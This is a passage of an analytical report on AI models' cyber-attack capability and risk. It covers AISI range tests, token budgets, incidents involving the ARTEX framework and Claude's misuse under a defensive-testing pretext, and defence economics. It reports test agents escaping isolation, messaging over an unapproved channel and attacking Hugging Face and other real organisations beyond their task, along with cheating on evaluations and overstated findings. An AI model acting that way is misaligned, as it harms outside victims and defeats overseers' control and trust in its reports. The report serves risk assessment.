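| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The perfect scores leave some uncertainty about reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

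The models also behaved in ways AISI had not seen on its previous ranges. AISI gave them only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography.

A large difference in capability can look small on an easy test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's network attack simulations and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but on Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. Both Astra models now have perfect scores on Zero Energy too, so only time and cost distinguish them on that test.

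### How the test conditions affect the result

Several features of Zero Energy, besides the lack of human defenders, made it easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. This may have helped the models, since their task was to recover a password hash. The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026. The misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outward-facing machines. Real networks contain such mistakes too.

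Other features of the test gave the models less to work with, which may have made it harder. The network was small, with no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. Mathur reports that the models also had no internet access. AISI had allowed it in earlier tests to give agents the same tools as an attacker, but tightened its controls after agents used that access against real systems. An attacker would have internet access and could also spend more, write better software to run the model, or steer it when it got stuck.

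AISI therefore describes its results as a minimum. That is reasonable for what the models could do to an unmonitored network like this one, but they could do worse against a real company, where a security team might cut off their access after an hour. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said that such attacks would be detectable, but that this only helps if defenders react in time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A similar attack on the hospital that began at midnight would finish before the hospital's two IT staff arrived for work.

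Testing the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions was the right way to find out what they can do. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers thought the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber designation of both models. But the results do not show what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do. They are more relevant to a thief who steals a model's weights, or to future users of an equally capable open-weight model. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI has found that they lag the best closed models by four to six months on cyber tasks. AISI has been more cautious about extrapolating. When it measured a similar gap earlier in 2026, it said that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent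 jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### A hardened network and fully hardened targets

GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened network, in every completed run. Irregular tested the same model and concluded that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These findings can both be true because the testers gave the model different problems.

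Most FrontierCyber problems are about particular products. To break a well-protected browser, for example, a model has to defeat the browser's layers of protection. Zero Energy was a network of many connected systems, so an attacker needed only one route to the target and could avoid the best-protected parts. A network with more systems also gives an attacker more combinations to try, and the Astra models could keep trying for many hours without interruption. Some of the network's protections were also off, so Zero Energy was not fully hardened.

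Irregular's assessment does not define "fully hardened", so this explanation is partly an inference. If it is right, strong protection in a single product can still stop these models, but a network of reasonably secure parts may not. Good login software would then not be enough on its own to protect the hospital.

### Test budgets and the length of tasks

A model processes text in small units called tokens, and testers must decide how many it may use before an attempt counts as a failure. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step corporate attack and a 7-step industrial one. Performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of tokens the models could use, whether from 1 million to 10 million or from 10 million to 100 million. The study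 found no point at which the gains stopped.

A low token limit can therefore make a capable model look harmless. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million might have reported a very different result. The right limit depends on the attacker, and at $168 a run, even the hospital gang could afford many attempts.

Budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI estimates how long its narrow cyber tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called the model's 80% time horizon. The time horizon measures difficulty, and the model may take more or less time than the expert.

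In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The newer figure covers the period since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

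2^(*t*/*d*)

The earlier estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times over a year, and the later one about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. There is also some support from outside cybersecurity. An organisation called METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. AISI calculates from METR's results that this length has doubled every 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024.

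There is good evidence that models are improving quickly, but the exact doubling time is uncertain. AISI's estimate of it nearly halved in three months. The estimate also assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, while the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used about 29 times as many. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. A doubling of the horizon does not mean that twice as many hospitals are vulnerable, because the tasks are narrow and have no defenders.

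Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. For instance, a model that finds the answer in a badly protected file passes without showing the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes, which takes longer as runs grow to tens of millions of tokens.

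### People with and without a model

AISI's ranges and Irregular's challenges test a model working alone, so they do not measure the uplift that the hospital gang would get. A controlled trial could. Researchers would randomly assign people to work with or without the model, let everyone use search engines and ordinary hacking tools, and compare the results:

Uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

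How much a model appears to help attackers in a trial depends heavily on who takes part. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 50% and experts' from 70% to 80% (invented figures). A trial with only experts would measure an uplift of 10 percentage points and miss the 48-point uplift among novices.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) mentions earlier evaluations that measured how much AI helped people in capture-the-flag challenges. Those evaluations predate the 2026 models, so they do not show how much Astra would help someone. The Hack The Box contest compared AI teams with human teams, so it did not measure how much AI helps people.

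Tests of models working alone still provide some information about novices. If a model can take over a network when given only the objective, then someone who cannot hack can do the same by obtaining the model and typing in the objective, though they would still need to set up the software that runs it and find a way into a real target. For a state agency that could already take over the network without the model, the model might mostly lower costs and allow more attacks at once, which a trial that counted only successes would not measure.

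A cheaper alternative to a trial is to ask models questions an attacker might ask and check whether the answers would help. Lukošiūtė and Swanda did this with 100 prompts, including one about how to search for access keys by reading data directly from part of the Linux file system. The models mostly complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. The prompts covered many of the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, but not initial access or lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others), both of which the hospital gang needs help with.

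### The case against capability tests

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at the technology company Cisco, used this exercise to illustrate a problem with many papers, which had presented success on a benchmark as direct evidence of risk. They argue that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A capability test identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It does not establish whether they will adopt the tool or how much damage they will do with it.

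Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing emails by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing so sharply, writing the emails was probably not what limited it. Tests of fluency may even have measured the wrong thing. They cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply.

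Counts of reported phishing do not show whether each message became more effective, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may simply have been slow to adopt AI.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also point to adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, subtly altered to make an AI system misread them. Researchers have written thousands of papers on these since 2013, but the pair found a striking absence of documented cases in which criminals had used the more sophisticated versions to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. The comparison is less convincing for models like Astra, because a gang without a skilled hacker has fewer easy alternatives, although it may be able to buy stolen passwords.

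The reasoning behind the criticism still holds after the 2026 results. Zero Energy tests capability much better than the puzzles available when Lukošiūtė and Swanda were writing in January 2025, but like those puzzles, it doesn't measure adoption or losses.

Their expectation that practical obstacles would limit the use of AI has held up less well. They list four things that encourage attackers to adopt a technology: lower costs, the ability to run many attacks at once, ease of use for people with little expertise, and better evasion of defences. The Zero Energy results point towards adoption on the first three, at least for an attacker who can get the model without its safeguards. A run costs a few hundred dollars at most, an attacker can start many runs, and the model needs no technical guidance once it is running. Evasion is the exception, given Irregular's results and the fact that AISI's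 test had no defenders. The objection that benchmarks are only stand-ins for real attacks has also become weaker, because GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in software that people use.

The phishing figures are too old to show whether attackers are adopting these models. They cover how criminals used text-writing chatbots in 2023 and provide almost no evidence about agents that can break into a network on their own.

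## What have real incidents shown?

Incidents provide some of the evidence about adoption and damage that capability tests don't. An analyst can use a documented attack to write a new scenario, check whether AI relieved a suspected bottleneck, or correct a forecast. But analysts only learn about attacks that somebody noticed, investigated and made public.

### Who records the attacks

Security companies publish threat-intelligence reports based on what they see on customers' machines and on servers that attackers leave exposed. These reports can describe an intrusion in detail, but the companies also sell protection against such intrusions. Microsoft's security blog, for instance, lists its report on an AI attack tool called ARTEX beside a post about a Microsoft product that helps defend against ARTEX. The number of attacks a company counts can also rise because its analysts have learned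 what to look for. The American company CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in the first four weeks of October, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike first publicly linked ARTEX to an attack in early October, so some of the increase may come from better recognition.

AI developers can see what customers ask their models to do, which security companies usually can't. But developers know much less about how people use other companies' models. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Anthropic and OpenAI would not see those requests. Google DeepMind's set of recorded attempts has the same limitation. Developers also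 choose which cases to disclose, except where a law such as California's requires a report.

Government investigators can collect evidence from many victims, but they publish little of it. At the end of November 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI attack tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the federal agencies. The alert is good evidence that these attacks happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

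All these sources miss attacks that nobody detected, which probably skews the record towards tools that are easy to detect. ARTEX does not try to hide its activity by default, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). An agent built for stealth might never appear in a report. Investigators can also miss the use of AI in an attack they detect, because a hacker who asks a chatbot for advice and types the commands himself may leave no sign of the AI on the victim's network.

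### Anthropic's espionage case

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got help from Anthropic's model, Claude, by presenting its work as defensive security testing. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports Anthropic's claim that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

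If that figure is a share of the labour, a group's staff would do only 10 to 20% of the work, and the group could run five to ten times as many operations, provided nothing else limited it. We can infer much less if the figure is a share of the actions, because an agent can probe a thousand network addresses while a person makes the one decision that matters, such as which ministry to spy on.

Outside security researchers questioned the claim when it appeared. Some complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings and claimed to have login details that did not work. Few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The 80 to 90% figure remains one company's estimate, although later cases make it more believable that the AI did most of the work.

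Anthropic has since scored misuse of its models by the techniques that people request. The espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although it did not stand out in the number of techniques it used. Anthropic attributes the danger to the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and link the stages of an attack. It expects scaffolding to become a better indicator of risk as more attackers use AI for the same techniques. Attackers do not have to build this software themselves. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that some attackers claimed on underground forums in 2025 to have used HexStrike AI, an open-source framework that connects models to more than 150 security tools, against newly disclosed flaws.

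### Tracing Countershift to its source

On 30 November 2026 the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help American organisations defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*, Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber work, said the campaign was a response to the growing use of tools such as ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn, which officials call agentic offensive frameworks. He said some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours.

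The three-hour figure also appears in Microsoft's October report on Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, and in the FBI's 13 November warning about ARTEX. The FBI may have its own examples, but its warning cites the same campaign, so these statements probably rest largely on the same intrusions.

ARTEX is a harness with no AI model of its own. An operator connects it to a model and sets a goal, then several AI agents plan and carry out the attack. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, supposedly for authorised security testing. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

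Storm-0940 used ARTEX in an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which provides IT management software. The details in Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* make the AI look less capable than the three-hour figure does. Automated password guessing against 327 accounts failed more than 151,000 times and never succeeded. The group got into customers' systems with stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's own applications, and it is unclear how it obtained them. It then signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes. The security firm Huntress thought the orderly sweep through customers suggested a script working from a list, which would not require a language model.

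CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of an operation by a different Chinese-linked group, Vapor Panda, so its report comes closer to a primary account of what the agents do. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In one exchange, the operator told the agents to find Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's monitoring software. Here a person supplied the idea for evading detection, and the earlier finding was that models are poor at this.

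The operator also gave the agents stolen material. The agents began their attack on a Greek government body with a 2022 file of authentication keys that the organisation had apparently never replaced, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). At a pharmaceutical company, by contrast, an agent combined two flaws to get in and then escalated its access to an administrator's account.

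Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a similar division of labour in attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, studied the network for about a day and paused for two weeks. They then installed software controlled by a model, which reached the network's administrator accounts in three to four days. AISI's simulated networks test this part of an attack, which has now been documented in real organisations.

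### What attackers gained

The clearest gain is speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person usually types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could issue more than 1,500. The number of commands is a crude measure, because an agent may waste many of them. One operator can also supervise several attacks at once. Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days.

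It is harder to tell whether ARTEX gives unskilled people abilities they lacked. The FBI warned that the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The most relevant cases come from South Korea, where CrowdStrike thinks one person based in China probably carried out attacks on financial institutions. Those attacks exposed the data of about 67,000 people. Separately, Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

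The seven people who attacked 90 organisations look similar to the four criminals in the hospital scenario. But neither Korean case establishes what the attackers could have done without ARTEX, so neither shows how much uplift it gave them.

Specialists disagree about how skilled even the best-known attackers using AI are. According to iTnews, Google's Rohit Nambiar called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for people who run tools they barely understand. CrowdStrike's Meyers describes Vapor Panda as already sophisticated. The campaign is evidence that AI lets weak attackers reach foreign ministries if Nambiar is right, but if Meyers is right, it mainly shows a capable group working on a larger scale. Meyers's view probably deserves more weight because CrowdStrike has tracked the group since 2021.

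Attackers do not seem to need much money. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found agents running large attacks for a few hundred dollars, though the agents still failed and reported successes that had not happened. Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign that stole access keys for AI models and used them to power its search for more keys. The owner of a stolen key is billed for the thief's use. Blocking the key cuts off that source of computing power, but the thief can look for another.

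Attackers can also use far more tokens than tests allow. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens, roughly 19 times the token count of the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. The two counts may not cover the same things, but a test that stops at 10 million tokens doesn't represent an attacker like this.

### Attempts and victims

Published victim counts vary widely because they measure different events. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. By 16 October, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 of them. A day later, it had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 organisations, including successful sign-ins at more than 300. Yet some news accounts of the FBI's warning say the attackers gained access to all 2,250.

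Vapor Panda presents the same problem. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, but told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140. The larger figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. The estimated chance that a targeted organisation suffers a break-in is about 4% using the confirmed figure and 70% using the larger one. The confirmed figure is surely too low, since investigators cannot examine every victim, and the larger one depends on a judgement that outsiders cannot check.

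The number of exposed control panels is an imperfect measure of how many attackers use ARTEX. The scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel exposed to the internet, but about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. Some exposed panels might also belong to legitimate testers, while careful attackers would hide their panels and not be counted.

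It is also unclear how many AI-assisted attacks add to the total and how many replace attacks that would have happened anyway. Sada El-Balad, an Egyptian news site, describes a Reuters survey of 16 technology, security and insurance firms, several of which reported that intrusions rose by 30 to 100% in October 2026. This suggests that total attacks are rising, but it is a second-hand account of a small sample, and the rise could have causes other than AI.

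### Attacks that nobody ordered

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had told them to attack something, but not Hugging Face.

An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their records suggested that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored. The immediate causes were therefore poor containment of the test and agents that went far beyond its limits to succeed in it.

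On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

AISI had a similar failure in its own testing, when agents used their live internet access against real people and systems outside their task. Other such incidents include unrequested access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

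These incidents have had far fewer known victims than human misuse. They are unusually well documented because a developer can keep a complete record of what its agents did, but the record is only useful if someone reads it in time. Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI had identified the source, and Anthropic publicly disclosed its faulty tests more than three months after the earliest one. Other developers may have unchecked records of similar incidents.

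### What a list of attackers leaves out

Experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in July 2025 had anticipated this kind of event in general terms. They warned that training a model to complete tasks might teach it to get around safeguards in its way, though they noted that this had appeared only in controlled experiments. They also cited the Morris Worm of 1988, a simple self-spreading program that escaped its author's control. Their warning was correct, but it did not identify a likely victim or setting. A concrete version might have described a developer running a hacking test with weak isolation, its agents attacking an outside company whose systems are relevant to the test, and the developer finding out a week later.

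Someone who starts by listing threat actors is unlikely to come up with that scenario. They would ask what criminals, spies and terrorists want, but would not think of an AI developer running a safety test. They would therefore miss the reason for the attack, and so how to prevent it.

Many safeguards against misuse rely on the developer being able to refuse, monitor or ban a customer. In these cases the developer was running the model itself, often with safeguards reduced to measure the model's full ability. The developer therefore has much more need of an isolated test network, tight limits on what agents can reach, live monitoring, a quick way to stop everything and a plan for telling the victim.

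The likelihood also depends on different quantities. The number of criminal attacks depends partly on how many criminals there are and what they expect to earn. For unrequested attacks, the number of tests matters. If each run has a probability *p* of leading to an attack on an outsider, then *N* runs produce this many on average:

Expected attacks = *N* × *p*

At an invented rate of one such attack per 100,000 runs, a developer that carries out a million runs a year should expect ten attacks a year on average. Those ten could come as one large incident, since hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack together.

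Potential victims are harder to identify too. A hospital can ask who would profit from stealing its records, but it can't learn that way whether an agent might use its systems for an unrelated task. It also can't assume that an attacker will reveal itself by demanding a ransom.

### Was AI use "incremental"?

The roundtable's participants broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and state groups still relied on phishing, stolen credentials and known flaws because these methods worked. One participant argued that attackers who already make plenty of money have little reason to build new tools.

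Evidence from early 2026 gave little reason to revise that view. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers' experiments with AI agents as "not yet observed at scale" and limited by unreliability. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said a human was typically still involved. In June, testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the move from prompting models to deploying agents the past year's most important structural shift, but still described attackers as "experimenting". By November, however, CISA was reporting numerous incidents and Microsoft had seen at least six groups using ARTEX.

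The participant who made the argument about incentives did not account for somebody else building the tool and giving it away. Once ARTEX was free, an attacker could try it without first deciding that it was worth developing. The roundtable was right that agents were unreliable over long tasks, but an operator who steps in at decision points can make up for much of that.

Its judgement about techniques has held up well. CISA says the new frameworks do not change attackers' methods or the flaws they target, and Microsoft says the same of ARTEX's techniques. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Meyers also sees greater speed and scale as the main danger.

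Participants had also expected better defences to push attackers away from software flaws and towards deceiving people. The ARTEX campaigns do not fit this prediction, because the FBI says the tool is particularly good at exploiting neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. AI-assisted fraud is still substantial, however. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of these losses, about 7% of all reported losses from such scams. The FBI says the totals may be too low, and victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

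"Incremental" is therefore still a fair description of the methods, but it understates the growth in how many organisations an attacker can reach. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and so concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents can examine an organisation's old websites and forgotten services one by one, so an attacker may now spend a few hours of an agent's time on a regional hospital that would never have justified a week of a skilled hacker's work.

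## How does AI's use in defence change the risk?

A hospital can use the same AI agent an attacker would use to search its forgotten web services for flaws. In research published in November 2026, Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane used Claude Opus and Sonnet, two of Anthropic's ordinary commercial models, to examine code that 33 British public bodies had put online. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* reports that he found problems in two-thirds of the 349 codebases. One body, the Planning Inspectorate, had left a working credential public for 18 months, and anyone who held it could read and change files across the organisation's Microsoft accounts.

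The Inspectorate fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report and said that no data breach had occurred. A criminal with the same subscription could have found and used the same credential. The risk therefore depended on who found the credential first and how quickly the owner responded.

### From discovery to repair

To fix a software flaw, someone first has to discover it and tell the software's maker. The maker then writes and tests a repair, called a patch, which every organisation that uses the software has to install. AI can speed up all of this work, but so far the evidence is much stronger for discovery than for the rest.

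Palo Alto Networks, a security company, built a system called NOVA that read the code of 3,915 open-source projects over two months. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), NOVA reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Older automated tools called fuzzers feed a program malformed input until it crashes, so they miss flaws that cause no crash. About 92% of NOVA's findings were outside the categories that fuzzers handle well. Many were mistakes in access control, where software checks who a user is but not whether that user is allowed to do what they asked.

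Only 85 of the findings matched publicly recorded flaws, and other people had published most of those two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. So independent searchers sometimes find the same flaw within weeks, which is a reason to hurry. But the small overlap may also mean that so many flaws remain that attackers would still have plenty to use after thousands were fixed. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, has not named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check either interpretation.

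Disclosure is also getting faster. A researcher who reports a flaw privately usually gives the maker a fixed period to respond before publishing the details. Anthropic will cut its default period for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, with exceptions, for reports it sends from January 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Governments warned* (2026). A shorter period puts pressure on slow companies and gives attackers less time to find the flaw independently. But if a company misses the deadline, the researcher may publish the details before customers have a patch.

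AI agents can scan new code and fix weaknesses in it, so patches take less time to write. However, CSIS notes that some experts have warned that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of cases. Someone still has to test each patch before it is installed, because a faulty one could, for example, stop a hospital's records system from opening.

The delay in installing patches is probably the hardest to shorten. Palo Alto Networks puts the industry average at 55 days. Much of that time goes on finding affected machines, checking that other software will still work, and choosing when to switch the system off. A model can help with the first two tasks, but it can't decide when a hospital ward, for example, can manage without its computers.

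### When faster defence leaves more exposure

Because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw, users have to install a patch before an attacker builds a working exploit from it. If both start on the day the patch appears, the dangerous period is

Exposure = installation time − exploit development time

or zero if installation finishes first. Here is an example with invented numbers:

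| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker develops an exploit | 20 days | 1 day |
| Organisation installs the patch | 30 days | 15 days |
| Exposure | 10 days | 14 days |

The organisation has halved the time it takes to install patches, but it is exposed for four days longer than before because the attacker saved 19 days and the organisation saved only 15. It would need to install patches within 11 days to return to its original exposure, and within one day to have none.

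An organisation that doesn't improve does far worse. The hospitals in the earlier scenario take about three weeks to install updates, so with the same exploit times, their exposure rises from 1 day to 20.

The example also suggests that this advantage for attackers has a limit. Once an exploit takes only a day to develop, attackers can save at most one more day, while the organisation can still save 14. Further progress on both sides would then mostly reduce exposure, which is one reason to think the worst period could be temporary.

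The number of patches matters too. The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, a Reuters story, cites research by the company VulnCheck which found that the number of flaws discovered has doubled in a year, partly because of AI. If the organisation in the example has twice as many flaws to patch, its total exposure rises from 10 flaw-days to 28. But each installed patch also permanently removes a flaw that an attacker might have found first. For such a zero-day, the formula above underestimates the exposure, which begins before the patch exists and which faster discovery by defenders directly reduces.

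Attackers don't always have a working exploit soon after a flaw is disclosed. In October 2026 researchers disclosed weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. Some site owners, including governments, did not think they could patch in time and took their sites offline. The threat-intelligence firm Hunt.io saw aggressive attempts to exploit the main flaw, but a day after the outages began, the criminals it tracked still seemed to lack a working tool. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, however, had seen anecdotal evidence of successful break-ins. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used program curl, argued that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit.

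If Stenberg is right, a count of newly discovered flaws overstates the danger. But the site owners could not know in advance whether this flaw was one of the difficult ones, and their users lost the service either way.

### Arguments for each side

Patching is only part of the contest between attackers and defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, then considers how different levels of AI progress would affect each. It adds 48 claims by other scholars about the character of cyber conflict.

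An attacker needs to succeed only once and chooses the target, the moment and the goal. Defenders need their systems to work reliably and face more bureaucracy than attackers do. But defenders design the network that the attacker has to cross, can watch what happens on it and can recover after an attack. An attack also takes time, and the attacker may have to get through every layer of defence.

An attacker may need only one route into a network to succeed, but still has to get past every layer of defence on that route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has ten independent routes in and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past any one barrier. With one barrier on each route, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With three barriers on each route, it is only about 1%. Now suppose AI raises the chance of passing each barrier to 50%. With one barrier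 on each route, the attacker almost always gets in. With three, the chance is about 74%, so the extra layers still help, but much less than before.

Evidence since Lohn wrote has weakened some of the arguments more than others. The time an attack takes gives defenders little protection when agents can take over a simulated network overnight. The argument that defenders can watch their network has held up better, since Irregular found that evasion barely improved between two generations of OpenAI models. Attackers can also still tolerate failure better than defenders, because a criminal gang usually loses only a little computing time when an exploit fails, whereas a failed patch can close a clinic.

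Lohn concluded that cybersecurity has too many aspects for a single answer on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. He listed 44 ways AI might affect it and called his assessments of them preliminary. He also noted that "balance" can refer to money, damage, political leverage or inconvenience, and that published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of up to a million. A claim that AI "favours the attacker" should therefore specify at least the attacker, the defender and the measure used.

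### Who can keep up

Large organisations can pay for skilled teams to watch their networks day and night, but small ones cannot. AI could narrow or widen this gap. A cheap model might give a small hospital some of the expertise it could never afford to hire. It might also produce a list of 300 problems, far more than the hospital's two IT staff can fix.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expected the second outcome for many organisations. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reports his warning in October 2025 that AI would reveal far more weaknesses than Britain could sort through and fix. He expected a "painful correction" for those unable to use AI in defence, then a much better situation overall.

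Organisations already fixed software flaws at very different speeds before the 2026 models appeared. SecurityInfoWatch's *Veracode finds public sector application risk is increasing with government security debt* (2025) reports a comparison of public bodies by the security company Veracode, in which the leaders fixed more than 9% of their application flaws each month and the laggards fixed 0.1%. If each group kept fixing that share of its remaining flaws and no new ones appeared, the leaders would clear half in about seven months and the laggards in almost 58 years. A model that tripled a laggard's repair rate would still leave it needing about 19 years to clear half its flaws.

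The age of the software matters as much as the size of the organisation. A developer who uses AI to check a new program can fix a flaw before anyone installs the program, so attackers have no chance to exploit it. An old system may depend on a company that no longer exists, or on equipment that stops working if anyone updates it. AI can find flaws in such a system that nobody can fix, and the system then stays exposed until its owner isolates or replaces it.

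Old systems are common in the places that worry governments. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports that British government departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. The NCSC's 2026 annual report describes energy systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

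### What the British trials found and fixed

The British government has published some of the clearest results on AI in defence. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the government's first trial, a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine organisations used frontier models to scan government code that was already public. The participants made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding the cost of their time.

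One serious flaw was in the automation behind an important digital service. Developers propose changes to the service's public code and discuss them in comments. An outsider could post a specially written comment, and the automation would run part of it as a command. That could have exposed the automation's credentials and let the outsider tamper with the code.

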